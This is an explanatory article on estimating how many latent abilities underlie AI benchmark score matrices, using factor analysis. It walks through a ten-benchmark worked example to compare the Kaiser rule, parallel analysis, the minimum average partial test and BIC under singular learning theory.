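# How many abilities lie behind AI benchmark scores, and how the number is estimated

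## The score matrix and the factor model

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, on dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, programming, reading, science and other fields. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most of the others. Psychologists studying human intelligence have long asked how many underlying differences between test-takers are enough to explain such a pattern. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, they have used factor analysis, a family of methods for explaining the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Researchers now apply these methods to AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of test items.

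Their answers differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks as effectively two-dimensional. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, settled on five for 4,395 models and 19 tasks. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, settled on eight for 60 models and 44 tasks. The studies use different data and different rules for counting. More basically, they do not all count the same kind of thing.

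### The score matrix

Every estimate of the number of abilities starts from a score matrix, a table with one row for each of n AI models and one column for each of p benchmarks. Some matrices are complete. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran each of 65 models on all 163 of their tasks with the same evaluation software. Other matrices have many empty cells. The one in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* combines developers' own reports with third-party results, which may differ in prompts, software and benchmark version. Rerunning a model on identical prompts can shift its score by one to three points, and changing the evaluation software can shift it by more than five, so every score matrix contains a good deal of noise.

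Factor analysis works on the correlations between columns. The correlation between two benchmarks is a number from −1 to 1 that is high when the same models do well on both. In Kearns's data, which come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, a task about penguins in a table and a task about coloured objects correlate at 0.93. Both require a model to recall attributes from a structured list. A task on sports and a logic puzzle about liars correlate at only 0.11. Negative correlations are rare in such tables. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Psychologists find the same pattern in human test scores and call it a positive manifold.

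The first step in computing a correlation is to standardise each column by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has mean zero and variance one. This discards each benchmark's original average and spread, so the correlations would not change if every model gained ten points on a benchmark.

### The factor model

The factor model describes the standardised scores of one AI model by the equation

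x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of the model's p scores, and f is the list of its values on k factors. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings with p rows and k columns. A loading measures how strongly a benchmark's score depends on a factor. If the loading is 0.8, a model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the benchmark, other things equal. The last term, e, is the part of each benchmark score that the factors don't account for.

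In the basic version the factors have variance one and are uncorrelated with each other and with the leftovers. The assumption that does most of the work concerns the leftovers themselves. The leftover on one benchmark must be uncorrelated with the leftover on every other, so anything that two benchmarks have in common has to pass through the factors. From these assumptions it follows that

covariance of x = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

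where Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ (capital psi) is a p × p table with the unique variances ψ₁ to ψₚ on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For standardised scores the covariance is the correlation matrix, the table of all the pairwise correlations with ones on its diagonal.

Off the diagonal, Ψ is zero, so the correlation between two benchmarks is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. With one factor and loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation must be 0.72. On the diagonal, the equation splits each benchmark's variance of one into its communality, the sum of its squared loadings, and its unique variance, the rest. A benchmark with a single loading of 0.9 has a communality of 0.81 and a unique variance of 0.19.

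A benchmark's unique variance contains noise, but also any real skill that no other benchmark in the table tests. We can't tell the two apart from the correlations. In the eight-factor model that Maimon and colleagues fitted to 44 tasks, the largest unique variance was 0.38, for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects.

### Ten invented benchmarks

A small invented example with a known answer helps explain the rest. It has ten benchmarks in two groups of five, A and B. Any two benchmarks from the same group correlate at 0.79, and any two from different groups at 0.68. These values match the median rank correlations that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found within and between categories of real benchmarks.

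One factor cannot produce this matrix. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If benchmarks 1 and 2 are in group A and benchmarks 3 and 4 are in group B, the correlation of 1 with 2 times the correlation of 3 with 4 equals the product of all four loadings. So does the correlation of 1 with 3 times the correlation of 2 with 4. The two results would therefore have to be equal, but in this matrix they are 0.79² = 0.62 and 0.68² = 0.46.

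Two factors produce it exactly. Every benchmark loads 0.857 on the first, a general factor. The second is a contrast between the groups, on which the benchmarks in group A load 0.235 and those in group B load −0.235. Benchmarks from the same group then correlate at 0.857² + 0.235² = 0.79, and benchmarks from different groups at 0.857² − 0.235² = 0.68. Each benchmark keeps a unique variance of 0.21. The true number of factors is two, but the general factor accounts for 73.5% of the total variance and the contrast for only 5.5%. An analyst with scores from a limited number of models would have inexact correlations and could easily miss the contrast.

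### Factors and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the other common way to compress a score matrix. It finds p weighted sums of the benchmark scores, called components, with the squared weights in each adding up to one. The first component has the largest possible variance, and each later one has the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with those before it. The variance of each component is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix.

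In the example, one can work out the eigenvalues by hand. The component with the most variance weights all ten benchmarks equally. Its eigenvalue is the sum of one benchmark's correlations with itself, the four others in its group and the five outside it, which is 1 + 4 × 0.79 + 5 × 0.68 = 7.56. The second component is group A minus group B. The five outside correlations are now subtracted, so its eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.79 − 5 × 0.68 = 0.76. The remaining eight components contrast benchmarks within a group, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. The ten eigenvalues sum to 10 because each standardised benchmark has a variance of one.

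PCA has no counterpart to Ψ, so each of the ten eigenvalues includes 0.21 of unique variance. The first, 7.56, is 7.35 of shared variance plus 0.21, and the second, 0.76, is 0.55 plus 0.21. If an analyst rebuilds the correlation matrix from the first two components, the correlations between groups are correct at 0.68, but those within groups are too high at 0.83, and the diagonal is 0.83 instead of 1. The two-factor model reproduces every entry correctly. PCA needs all ten components to do that, so the number of components to keep is always a decision about where to stop, whereas the factor model can have a true value of k.

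Kearns describes PCA as a factor model in which the error term is zero. If one benchmark has an odd answer format that trips up certain AI models, a factor model can attribute the effect to that benchmark's unique variance. PCA has no such term, so the effect is absorbed into the components.

How much this matters depends on the table. In the example, the difference is tiny, with loadings of 0.87 on the large component and 0.86 on the general factor. Maimon and colleagues ran both methods on their 60 models and 44 tasks and found larger differences beyond the strongest dimension, where several components rested on a single task. They also compared average scores on their factors with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.73 for the factors and 0.28 for the components. This is weak evidence that factors track human preferences,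 because the comparison covers only 13 models and a plain average of the task scores did better than either method, at about 0.86. The single-task components are better evidence that the methods differ, because factor analysis separates out the variance unique to each task and so should avoid such components.

The difference also affects how to read the published counts. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, "effectively two-dimensional" means that two dimensions approximate the whole score matrix well, including the variance unique to each benchmark. This is a separate property from having two common factors, and neither implies the other.

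### Rotation

Other loadings would fit the ten benchmarks exactly as well as those given above. Rotating the k factor axes without changing the angles between them replaces Λ by ΛQ, where Q is a matrix for which QQᵀ is the identity. The predicted correlations stay the same because (ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, so the fit to any data also stays the same.

If the factors may correlate with each other, there is still more freedom. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, write the general form as ΛΦΛᵀ + E, where Φ holds the variances and correlations of the factors and E plays the part of Ψ. Three descriptions of the example, all of them exact, show how different the same result can look:

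| Description | Loadings, group A | Loadings, group B | Correlation of the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a contrast | 0.857 and 0.235 | 0.857 and −0.235 | 0 |
| Two overlapping abilities | 0.772 and 0.440 | 0.440 and 0.772 | 0 |
| Two abilities, one per group | 0.889 and 0 | 0 and 0.889 | 0.861 |

The top row alone suggests that one general ability dominates, but the bottom row suggests two distinct abilities that tend to go together. The scores in the matrix can't be used to determine which interpretation is right. Analysts choose a rotation that makes the loadings easy to read, often one such as varimax, which pushes each loading towards either a large value or zero while keeping the factors uncorrelated.

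Naming the factors comes after rotation and requires further judgement. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that lets factors correlate, and report that varimax gave very similar results. A cognitive scientist among them had labelled each task with the ability it seemed to test, and they named the factors by looking at which labels clustered on each one. Mathematics problems load heavily on the factor they called "reasoning", but its highest loading belongs to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, which the same annotator had labelled as domain knowledge. A task that involves classifying toxic comments also loads at 0.83. "Reasoning" may be the best short name for that mixture, but another reader could defend a different one. Maimon and colleagues had language models propose names based on the highest-loading tasks, and they state that the names don't affect the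 loadings or the models' scores.

Rotation doesn't change the number of factors, but a model with more factors can reproduce the same correlations. The ten-benchmark matrix also has an exact description with three factors. Every benchmark loads 0.825 on a general factor, and each group has its own factor with loadings of 0.332. The within-group correlation is then 0.68 + 0.11 = 0.79, as before. Olav Reiersøl showed in 1950 that once some number of factors fits, infinitely many solutions with more factors fit too, as *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2022) recounts. Analysts should therefore estimate the smallest k that reproduces the correlations. In this example it is two, even if an analyst finds the three-factor version easier to discuss. The extra solutions also make the larger model singular, which undermines the usual formulas for comparing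 one k with another.

### How many factors a table can support

There is a ceiling on k, and it follows from counting. A model with k factors has kp loadings and p unique variances, (k+1)p numbers in all. Rotation makes some of them redundant, because one can turn the axes so as to set k(k−1)/2 of the loadings to zero without any change in fit. That leaves

(k+1)p − k(k−1)/2

free parameters, the count that Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, give for the dimension of the model. A covariance matrix for p benchmarks has p(p+1)/2 distinct entries. When the parameters outnumber the entries, a typical matrix no longer determines them.

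With six benchmarks there are 21 entries. Three factors use 21 parameters and four would need 24, so six benchmarks allow at most three factors. Ten benchmarks have 55 entries; six factors use all 55, seven would need 59, and the ceiling is six. Solving for k gives a general formula, the Ledermann bound, which *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) states as

k ≤ (2p + 1 − √(8p + 1)) / 2

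Walter Ledermann proposed the bound in 1937 as a rule of thumb, since counting equations alone does not prove that their solution is unique. According to *Multi-Channel Factor Analysis* (2024), Alexander Shapiro and later Paul Bekker and Jos ten Berge showed that, within the bound, a typical covariance matrix splits into a shared part and a unique part in only one way. Some special matrices within the bound split in more than one way, and some with more factors than the bound allows still have a unique solution.

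Ten benchmarks allow at most six factors. A six-factor model has 55 parameters, as many as there are entries to explain, so a good fit is no evidence for the model. A two-factor model has 29 parameters, which leaves 26 relations among the correlations that real data could violate.

The ceiling on the number of factors does little to explain why published answers vary. It is 13 for Kearns's 19 tasks and 35 for the 44 tasks of Maimon and colleagues, far above the five and eight factors they report. The ceiling does limit analyses that use few benchmarks. An analysis of five benchmarks can find at most two factors, however varied the models' abilities are.

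### Why k is not a count of abilities

A factor is a variable that differs across the models in the table and affects several of the benchmarks. An ability is not counted in k if all the models have it to the same degree or if it affects at most one benchmark.

An ability that all the tested models have to the same degree does not show up in the factor model, because it adds the same amount to every model's score on a benchmark, and standardising the scores removes it. For example, nearly every current language model can write a grammatical English sentence, and nearly every benchmark depends on this in some way. An ability that no tested model has drops out for the same reason. Such abilities may be indispensable for the tasks, or they may be the ones people worry about most. They would count only if someone added models that differ in them.

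An ability that varies widely among AI models but affects only one benchmark is counted in that benchmark's unique variance. In the ten-benchmark example, the unique variances of 0.21 could be pure noise or ten separate skills, and k would be two either way. If someone wrote two more benchmarks for one of those skills, their correlations with the original would require a third factor, so the estimate of k would rise even though no AI model had changed.

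Factor analysis can also count several abilities as one if they always vary together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ("Claudiness" is a minor dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models score highest) contrasts two explanations for the single dimension that dominates benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Scores rise together in both worlds and the tables look much the same, so a one-factor result can't show which explanation is right. Epoch AI takes the minor dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because a developer's focus on agentic coding did not also produce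 exceptional performance in mathematics.

A factor also doesn't have to be an ability. It can be anything that differs between models and affects many scores, and model size is an obvious candidate. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in the BIG-Bench Hard scores is largely a proxy for size. Krakauer makes a related point about the psychological term "general intelligence", which describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many there are. Vocabulary and arithmetic are still two abilities even in a population where people who are better at one are always better at the other.

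## Rules that read the number off the eigenvalues

The correlation matrix of the ten invented benchmarks has one eigenvalue of 7.56, one of 0.76 and eight of 0.21. An analyst with real scores would see such a list without knowing that two factors produced it. The oldest and still most common ways of choosing k set a cut-off and count the eigenvalues above it.

### The Kaiser rule and the scree plot

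The Kaiser rule, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1960, keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1. If no two benchmarks correlated, every eigenvalue would be exactly 1, so a larger one suggests shared variance. A component with an eigenvalue below 1 also accounts for less variance than a single benchmark, so it seems hardly worth keeping.

This reasoning holds for the true correlations, but analysts only have estimates. Correlations computed from a limited number of models are never exactly zero, and PCA picks out the weighted sums in which the chance correlations add up. *An empirical Kaiser criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) explains that for a large table with n rows and p unrelated columns, the eigenvalues run from about (1 − √(p/n))² to about (1 + √(p/n))². With 100 models and ten benchmarks, the range is 0.47 to 1.73. Four or five of the ten eigenvalues will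 then exceed 1, and the Kaiser rule will count each of them as a factor even though the benchmarks are unrelated.

The Kaiser rule can also give too few factors, even when the correlations are known exactly. Louis Guttman showed in 1954 that the number of eigenvalues above 1 is a lower bound on the number of factors, but people who use the rule treat it as the answer. The psychologist Bill Revelle, quoted in McArdle (2016), calls it the worst rule for choosing the number of factors, though he says there is no best one. It is still the default in widely used statistics packages such as SPSS and SAS.

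In Raymond Cattell's scree plot (1966), the analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order, looks for the "elbow" where the curve levels off, and keeps the components to the left of it. There is no fixed cut-off, so readers can disagree about where the elbow is. In the ten-benchmark example, the curve drops from 7.56 to 0.76 and then to a flat line at 0.21. A careful reader would put the elbow at the third eigenvalue and keep two components. But the second drop looks small on an axis that reaches 7.56, so another reader might keep only one. In the simulations in *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches*, the scree plot gave the right number most of the time, but the count varied a lot between data sets because many of the plots were ambiguous.

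### Parallel analysis

Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, kept Kaiser's idea but corrected it for sampling error. His method, which later authors named parallel analysis, replaces the fixed cut-off of 1 with the eigenvalues of random data. It has five steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
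2. Make a random table with the same number of rows and columns, in which the columns are unrelated. Horn filled it with random normal numbers. Buja and Eyuboglu (1992) instead shuffled each column of the real table separately, which preserves each benchmark's distribution of scores but breaks the link between benchmarks.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the random table, sort them, and repeat the exercise many times. Caron (2019) gives 100 to 1,000 repetitions as usual.
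4. At each rank, take the mean of the random eigenvalues, as Horn did, or their 95th percentile, as Glorfeld proposed in 1995.
5. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the reference for the largest random one, then the second with the second, and so on. Stop at the first failure and keep everything before it.

*Re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of ATE following changes in euthanasia regulations* compares the eigenvalues from a ten-variable survey of 778 people's attitudes to euthanasia with those from random data. The first three survey eigenvalues were 5.139, 1.179 and 0.872, and the corresponding 95th percentiles from 1,000 random data sets were 1.229, 1.163 and 1.116. The first eigenvalue is well above its threshold, the second is above by 0.016 and the third is below, so the analysts kept two components.

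The choice between the mean and the 95th percentile could matter in a case as close as that one, but on average it seems to matter little. *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* cites three simulation studies that found no difference. Replacing the Kaiser rule with parallel analysis can change the number of factors a lot. In Horn's own example, with 297 people and 65 ability measures, the Kaiser rule gave 16 factors and parallel analysis gave nine, according to a 2016 retrospective in Psychometrika.

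At each rank, parallel analysis checks whether the real eigenvalue is larger than expected if the columns were unrelated. This assumes that the rows are independent draws, which is doubtful for AI models that share a developer or a base model. It also assumes that data with no factors are the right comparison at every rank. *Considering Horn's parallel analysis from a random matrix theory point of view* (Saccenti and Timmerman, 2017) shows that this comparison is right for the first eigenvalue, where parallel analysis is a proper statistical test. Testing the second requires knowing how large it tends to be given the first, which the random tables don't show.

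### The verdict on the ten benchmarks

Suppose an analyst has scores for 100 models on the ten benchmarks. The first eigenvalue, 7.56, is large enough to count as a factor under any rule. The second is 0.76, below the Kaiser rule's cutoff of 1, so that rule keeps only one factor.

Parallel analysis also stops after the first eigenvalue. The theory behind the range of 0.47 to 1.73 also gives a typical value for each rank, and Braeken and van Assen found these values practically indistinguishable from the means of simulated data. For a table of this shape, the largest random eigenvalue is about 1.56 and the second about 1.38. The real second eigenvalue is 0.76, little more than half the random one, and random data produce a value that low only around the seventh or eighth rank. Sampling error would shift the real eigenvalue by about 0.1, far too little to change the result.

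More models would not help either rule find the second factor. As the number of models grows, the random eigenvalues all approach 1, so parallel analysis turns into the Kaiser rule, and the second eigenvalue, 0.76, is still below 1.

More benchmarks would make the second factor easier to detect. With m benchmarks in each group and the same correlations as before, the second eigenvalue is 0.21 + 0.11m, which is 0.76 for groups of five and 1.09 for groups of eight. The Kaiser rule would therefore give one factor with ten benchmarks and two with sixteen, although the same two factors lie behind both tables. Parallel analysis would also give two with sixteen benchmarks, but only if the table had many more than 100 models.

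### How a strong factor hides a weaker one

In the example, the first eigenvalue is 7.56 out of a fixed total of 10, which leaves 2.44 for the other nine, an average of 0.27. In a random table the first is only 1.56, and the other nine average 0.94. So when the analyst compares the second eigenvalues, the example table has little variance left and the random table has most of it left.

Each benchmark has a unique variance of 0.21, so noise alone would produce eigenvalues up to about 0.21 × 1.73 = 0.36. The second factor's eigenvalue is twice that. But shuffling a column keeps the variance that came from the general factor and makes it look like noise, so each shuffled column has a variance of 1, nearly five times that of the true noise.

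Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, worked out the theory of this effect and named it shadowing. He measures a factor's strength by the largest singular value of its contribution to the data, which in the example is the square root of the variance it explains. By his rough calculation, parallel analysis misses a factor if its share of the total strength of all factors is below about

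1/√n + 1/√p

In the example, the strengths are √7.35 = 2.71 and √0.55 = 0.74, so the second factor's share is 0.21, well below the threshold of 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42. The formula gives only an order of magnitude. In a simulation with 500 rows and 300 columns, it predicted a threshold of about 0.10, but the weaker factor disappeared at a share of about 0.17.

The formula suggests that shadowing is a serious problem for tables of AI scores, because they cover few tasks. The threshold is 0.38 for a table the size of Burnell and colleagues' (29 models and 27 tasks). It is still 0.24 for one the size of Kearns's (4,395 models but only 19 tasks), and nearly all of that is due to the number of tasks.

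Dobriban also proved when permutation does work. Shuffling has to destroy the factors while leaving the noise unchanged, and the main conditions for this are that the table has many columns and that each factor loads on more than a few of them. The second condition is easy to meet. In one simulation, a factor that affected only six of 300 variables was enough. The condition fails if a factor loads on a single column, because shuffling one column on its own changes nothing that matters. Under these conditions, and as long as no factor is too strong, parallel analysis finds all the factors that are clearly above the noise and none that are clearly below it. The proof covers tables in which the number of columns grows at least in proportion to the number of rows. It doesn't cover a table with thousands of models and 19 tasks, where Dobriban expects the method to find too few factors.

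Other researchers had seen the same failure. *Searching for G*, a paper on a test of abstract reasoning, warns that parallel analysis on components tends to suggest only one component when the factors are highly correlated. Braeken and van Assen simulated 200 people answering 20 questions, five for each of four factors that correlated at 0.6, and parallel analysis found one factor. The second to fourth eigenvalues are small whenever factors are highly correlated and each has few variables. Both conditions hold for the ten benchmarks, whose two group abilities correlate at 0.86.

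Parallel analysis can also count too many components if the analyst doesn't standardise the scores. Saccenti and Timmerman simulated covariance matrices, in which the total variance isn't fixed, so a strong first component doesn't shrink the other eigenvalues. When only the first component is real, the second eigenvalue is the largest one produced by noise, but parallel analysis compares it with the second largest from random data. As the first component grew, the false positive rate for the second rose to about 50%, instead of the intended 5%.

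### Repairs

One fix is to run parallel analysis on the reduced correlation matrix. The analyst replaces each 1 on the diagonal with an estimate of the benchmark's communality, usually the share of its variance that the other benchmarks can predict, and does the same for the random tables. With the true communalities of 0.79, the eigenvalues in the example become 7.35, 0.55 and eight zeros. In a random table with 100 rows, nine columns predict about 9% of the tenth's variance by chance, so each random eigenvalue drops by about 0.91, and the second falls from 1.38 to about 0.47. The second factor now passes, at 0.55 against 0.47, but the margin is so small that the result could depend on whether the analyst uses the mean or the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues.

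Very small factors can also exceed the lower reference. *Development and preliminary psychometric evaluation of a modified Chinese instrument*, on a questionnaire about diabetes and exercise, reports eigenvalues of 10.78, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.16 in one sample, against references of 0.57, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.24. The first three exceed their references, so the result is three factors, although the first is 18 times as large as the second. Evidence that this version does better overall is mixed. In a simulation study by Timmerman and Lorenzo-Seva, cited in *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality*, Horn's original was more accurate.

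A more direct repair, proposed by Green and colleagues in 2012, is to include the factors already found in the random data used to test for the next one. To test for a second factor, the analyst fits a one-factor model to the real scores, simulates many tables from it, and compares their second eigenvalues with the real one. In the example, a single factor would give every pair of benchmarks a correlation of about 0.73, the average over all pairs. The remaining nine eigenvalues would have a true value of 0.27, and with 100 models chance would raise the largest of them to about 0.46 at most. The real second eigenvalue is clearly higher, at 0.76, so the analyst keeps the second factor. Tables simulated from a two-factor model would then have third eigenvalues close to the real one, so the count would normally stop at two, the correct number.

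Ruscio and Roche published a related method in the same year. It also simulates data from models with one factor, two factors and so on, but then finds the model whose eigenvalues come closest to the real ones. *The comparison data forest* adds that their simulated data reproduce the distribution of each variable, so skewed scores remain skewed. Braeken and van Assen report that both methods did considerably better than parallel analysis when factors were correlated, but object that the methods need heavy simulation and that no theory predicts when they will work. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* uses Green and colleagues' method with principal components, because the version built on the common factor model had performed very badly in recent simulations.

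Braeken and van Assen's own solution needs no simulation. The reference for the first eigenvalue is (1 + √(p/n))², the upper end of the range for random data. For each later eigenvalue, they multiply this number by the average variance that the earlier ones have left over. In the example this works out as follows:

| Rank | Eigenvalue | Average variance left | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.56 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
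| 2 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The second eigenvalue passes and the third fails, which correctly gives two factors. But the full method, the empirical Kaiser criterion, also requires every reference to be at least 1, and with that floor the second factor fails. Braeken and van Assen use the floor to avoid counting minor overlaps between questions as factors. In their example with four factors, two pairs of questions also shared something specific to the pair. The criterion found the four factors with the floor, but with unlimited data and no floor it would have found 14. However, the floor also rules out any real factor whose eigenvalue is below 1, no matter how many models the analyst has tested.

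Dobriban and Owen (2017) observe in *Deterministic parallel analysis* that the random tables only serve to estimate the largest eigenvalue that noise can produce. For large tables, theory gives this limit directly from the column variances, and for standardised scores it is the same (1 + √(p/n))². Their deterministic version gives the same answer every time and ran 10 to 15 times faster than the permutation method in their tests. On its own, it doesn't prevent shadowing. In a simulation with two factors, it found both until the stronger one was about five times as strong as the weaker, and it consistently missed the weaker one by a ratio of about seven. They note that such giant factors are common in real data and give students' overall ability in educational tests as an example.

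Their remedy is deflation. After accepting a factor, the analyst subtracts its estimated contribution from the data, recomputes the variances of the columns and derives a lower limit from them. In the example, the limit falls from 1.73 to 0.42 after the first factor, so the second passes. The limit then falls again, to 0.29. The third eigenvalue is the largest of the eight noise eigenvalues. Its true value is 0.21, but in a sample of 100 models it will typically be about 0.31, which is above the limit. The method would then accept a factor that doesn't exist, lower the limit once more, and probably continue.

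Dobriban and Owen found this kind of cascade in genetic data from 1,043 people at 9,730 positions on one chromosome. Ordinary parallel analysis gave 212 factors, the deterministic version 122, and the version with deflation 1,042, the most the table could hold. They therefore added a stricter condition, accepting a factor only if the data are good enough to estimate it accurately, which reduced the count to four. Plots showed structure in at least the first eight components, so they consider four a cautious answer. The four counts partly measure different things, since a factor can be detectable even when the data are too weak for anyone to say with confidence which variables it affects.

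### The minimum average partial test

In Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial test, from 1976, the analyst removes the first component from all the benchmarks, computes the correlations between what is left, and averages their squares. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the first two components removed, then the first three, and so on. The average falls as long as the components carry shared variance. Once they start to carry variance unique to particular benchmarks, removing them creates new correlations and the average rises. The estimate is the number of components removed when the average is lowest.

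For the exact matrix of the ten benchmarks, the average squared correlation is 0.534 with nothing removed, 0.063 after removing one component, 0.028 after two and at least 0.047 after three. The test therefore finds two factors, where the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis find one. It avoids their mistake because it has no cut-off for the size of an eigenvalue, so the amount of variance the first component uses up doesn't matter. However, the British Psychological Society's *Finding the magic number* reports that the test tends to underestimate the number of factors, though it may be more accurate than the Kaiser rule or the scree plot.

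### Why analysts still use parallel analysis

Parallel analysis takes seconds on a table of AI scores. The version that shuffles the real columns doesn't assume normal distributions, and Saccenti and Timmerman point out that even the version that uses normal random numbers works well when the real data aren't normal. This helps with benchmark scores, which often cluster near 0% or 100%.

Its main advantage is that it guards against mistaking noise for structure, which is a danger in small tables. With 29 models and 27 unrelated tasks, the first eigenvalue could reach about 3.9 by chance, and several more would be well above 1. An analyst who used only the Kaiser rule would report several abilities in data that contain none.

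In a table of standardised scores with one dominant factor, shadowing makes parallel analysis much more likely to miss a weak factor than to invent one. If it finds three factors, the table probably has at least three dimensions of shared variation, although some may come from near-duplicate benchmarks. Finding only one factor doesn't rule out a second like the one in the example.

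## Information criteria and why the factor model is singular

Parallel analysis uses only eigenvalues, whereas an information criterion requires fitting a factor model. The analyst fits the model covariance = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ with no factors, then with one, two, three and so on, and records the log-likelihood of each fit, which is the logarithm of the observed scores' probability density under the fitted model. The log-likelihood never falls as the number of factors, k, rises, because setting the extra loadings to zero recovers the smaller model. The criterion therefore subtracts a penalty that grows with k, and the analyst chooses the k with the highest penalized log-likelihood.

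The number of factors chosen then depends on the size of the penalty. In the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, the penalty is half the number of free parameters times log n, where log is the natural logarithm and n is the number of AI models. With ten benchmarks, a one-factor model has 20 free parameters and a two-factor model has 29, so at n = 100 the second factor has to raise the log-likelihood by 4.5 × 4.605 = 20.7. But the approximation behind this penalty fails when a model has more factors than are needed to fit the data, and the penalty is then too large.

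### Where BIC's penalty comes from

BIC approximates a Bayesian quantity called the marginal likelihood. For the k-factor model, it is the likelihood of the scores averaged over all possible loadings and unique variances, with weights from a prior distribution φ:

L = ∫ P(scores | θ) φ(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for all the parameters. If a model fits well only in a tiny part of its parameter space, the average likelihood is low, even if the best fit is excellent. Averaging therefore penalizes complexity without a separate penalty term. If every k is equally likely beforehand, the probability of each k given the scores is proportional to its marginal likelihood.

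The integral is hard to compute, so Schwarz approximated it for large n. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, outline the argument. With many rows of data, the likelihood is negligible except close to its maximum, at θ̂. Near that point, the log-likelihood is roughly a quadratic function, like a bowl turned upside down:

log P(scores | θ) ≈ log P(scores | θ̂) − (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂)

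J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves per row of data. The prior barely changes over such a small region, so one can treat it as constant. What remains is a standard Gaussian integral, and for d parameters it is proportional to n^(−d/2). Taking logarithms gives

log L = maximum log-likelihood − (d/2) log n + remainder

The remainder stays bounded as n grows. BIC is the same expression without the remainder.

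The result can also be explained geometrically. With n rows, the data narrow each parameter to a range about 1/√n wide. With d parameters, the share of the parameter space that fits well is therefore about (1/√n)^d, or n^(−d/2). The negative logarithm of that share is the penalty, so each parameter adds half of log n, or 2.3 points with 100 models.

### What goes wrong with a surplus factor

The derivation requires a single peak that curves downwards in every direction, which a factor model with too many factors doesn't have. Suppose an analyst fits three factors to the ten invented benchmarks, which need only two and have unique variances of 0.21. Suppose also that benchmark 1 has a loading of 0.3 on the third factor and the other nine have loadings of zero. The third factor then adds 0.09 to the variance of benchmark 1 and nothing to any correlation. If the unique variance of benchmark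 1 drops from 0.21 to 0.12, the model reproduces the same matrix as the two-factor model.

Any loading between −0.458 and 0.458 on any one of the ten benchmarks would fit equally well. The best-fitting parameter values therefore include ten line segments, which all cross at the point where the third factor's loadings are zero. The likelihood is flat along each segment, so J has no curvature in that direction and the Gaussian integral that gave n^(−d/2) no longer applies. Nguyen and Hirose (2026) use the same construction in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* to explain why the standard theory fails for factor models.

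Rotation also makes the loadings ambiguous, but the parameter count already accounts for that. Surplus factors make the model singular only at parameter values where a model with fewer factors would fit equally well, and those are the values that matter when the analyst is deciding whether to add a factor.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and J curves in every direction, and singular otherwise. Neural networks, hidden Markov models and mixtures of normal distributions are singular, and Watanabe argues that a model designed to extract hidden structure is naturally singular too.

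Drton and Plummer's example with a mixture model shows how large the error can be. The model combines two normal distributions and has three parameters, so according to BIC its log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the true distribution, should fall by 1.5 for each unit of log n. Drton and Plummer simulated 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 100. When the data came from a mixture of two distributions, the drop was 1.49. When they came from a single normal distribution, making the second component surplus, the drop was only 0.81, so BIC's penalty was nearly twice as large as it should have been.

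### The learning coefficient

Watanabe showed that the marginal likelihood of a singular model still follows a simple formula for large n:

log L = log-likelihood of the truth − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n + remainder

λ is the learning coefficient, which mathematicians also call the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives BIC's penalty again. In a singular model with a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, λ is at most d/2 and often less. The share of the parameter space that fits well shrinks like n^(−λ), apart from the log log term. When λ is smaller, more of the space fits well, so the penalty is smaller. In the mixture example with a surplus component, λ is 3/4 instead of 3/2.
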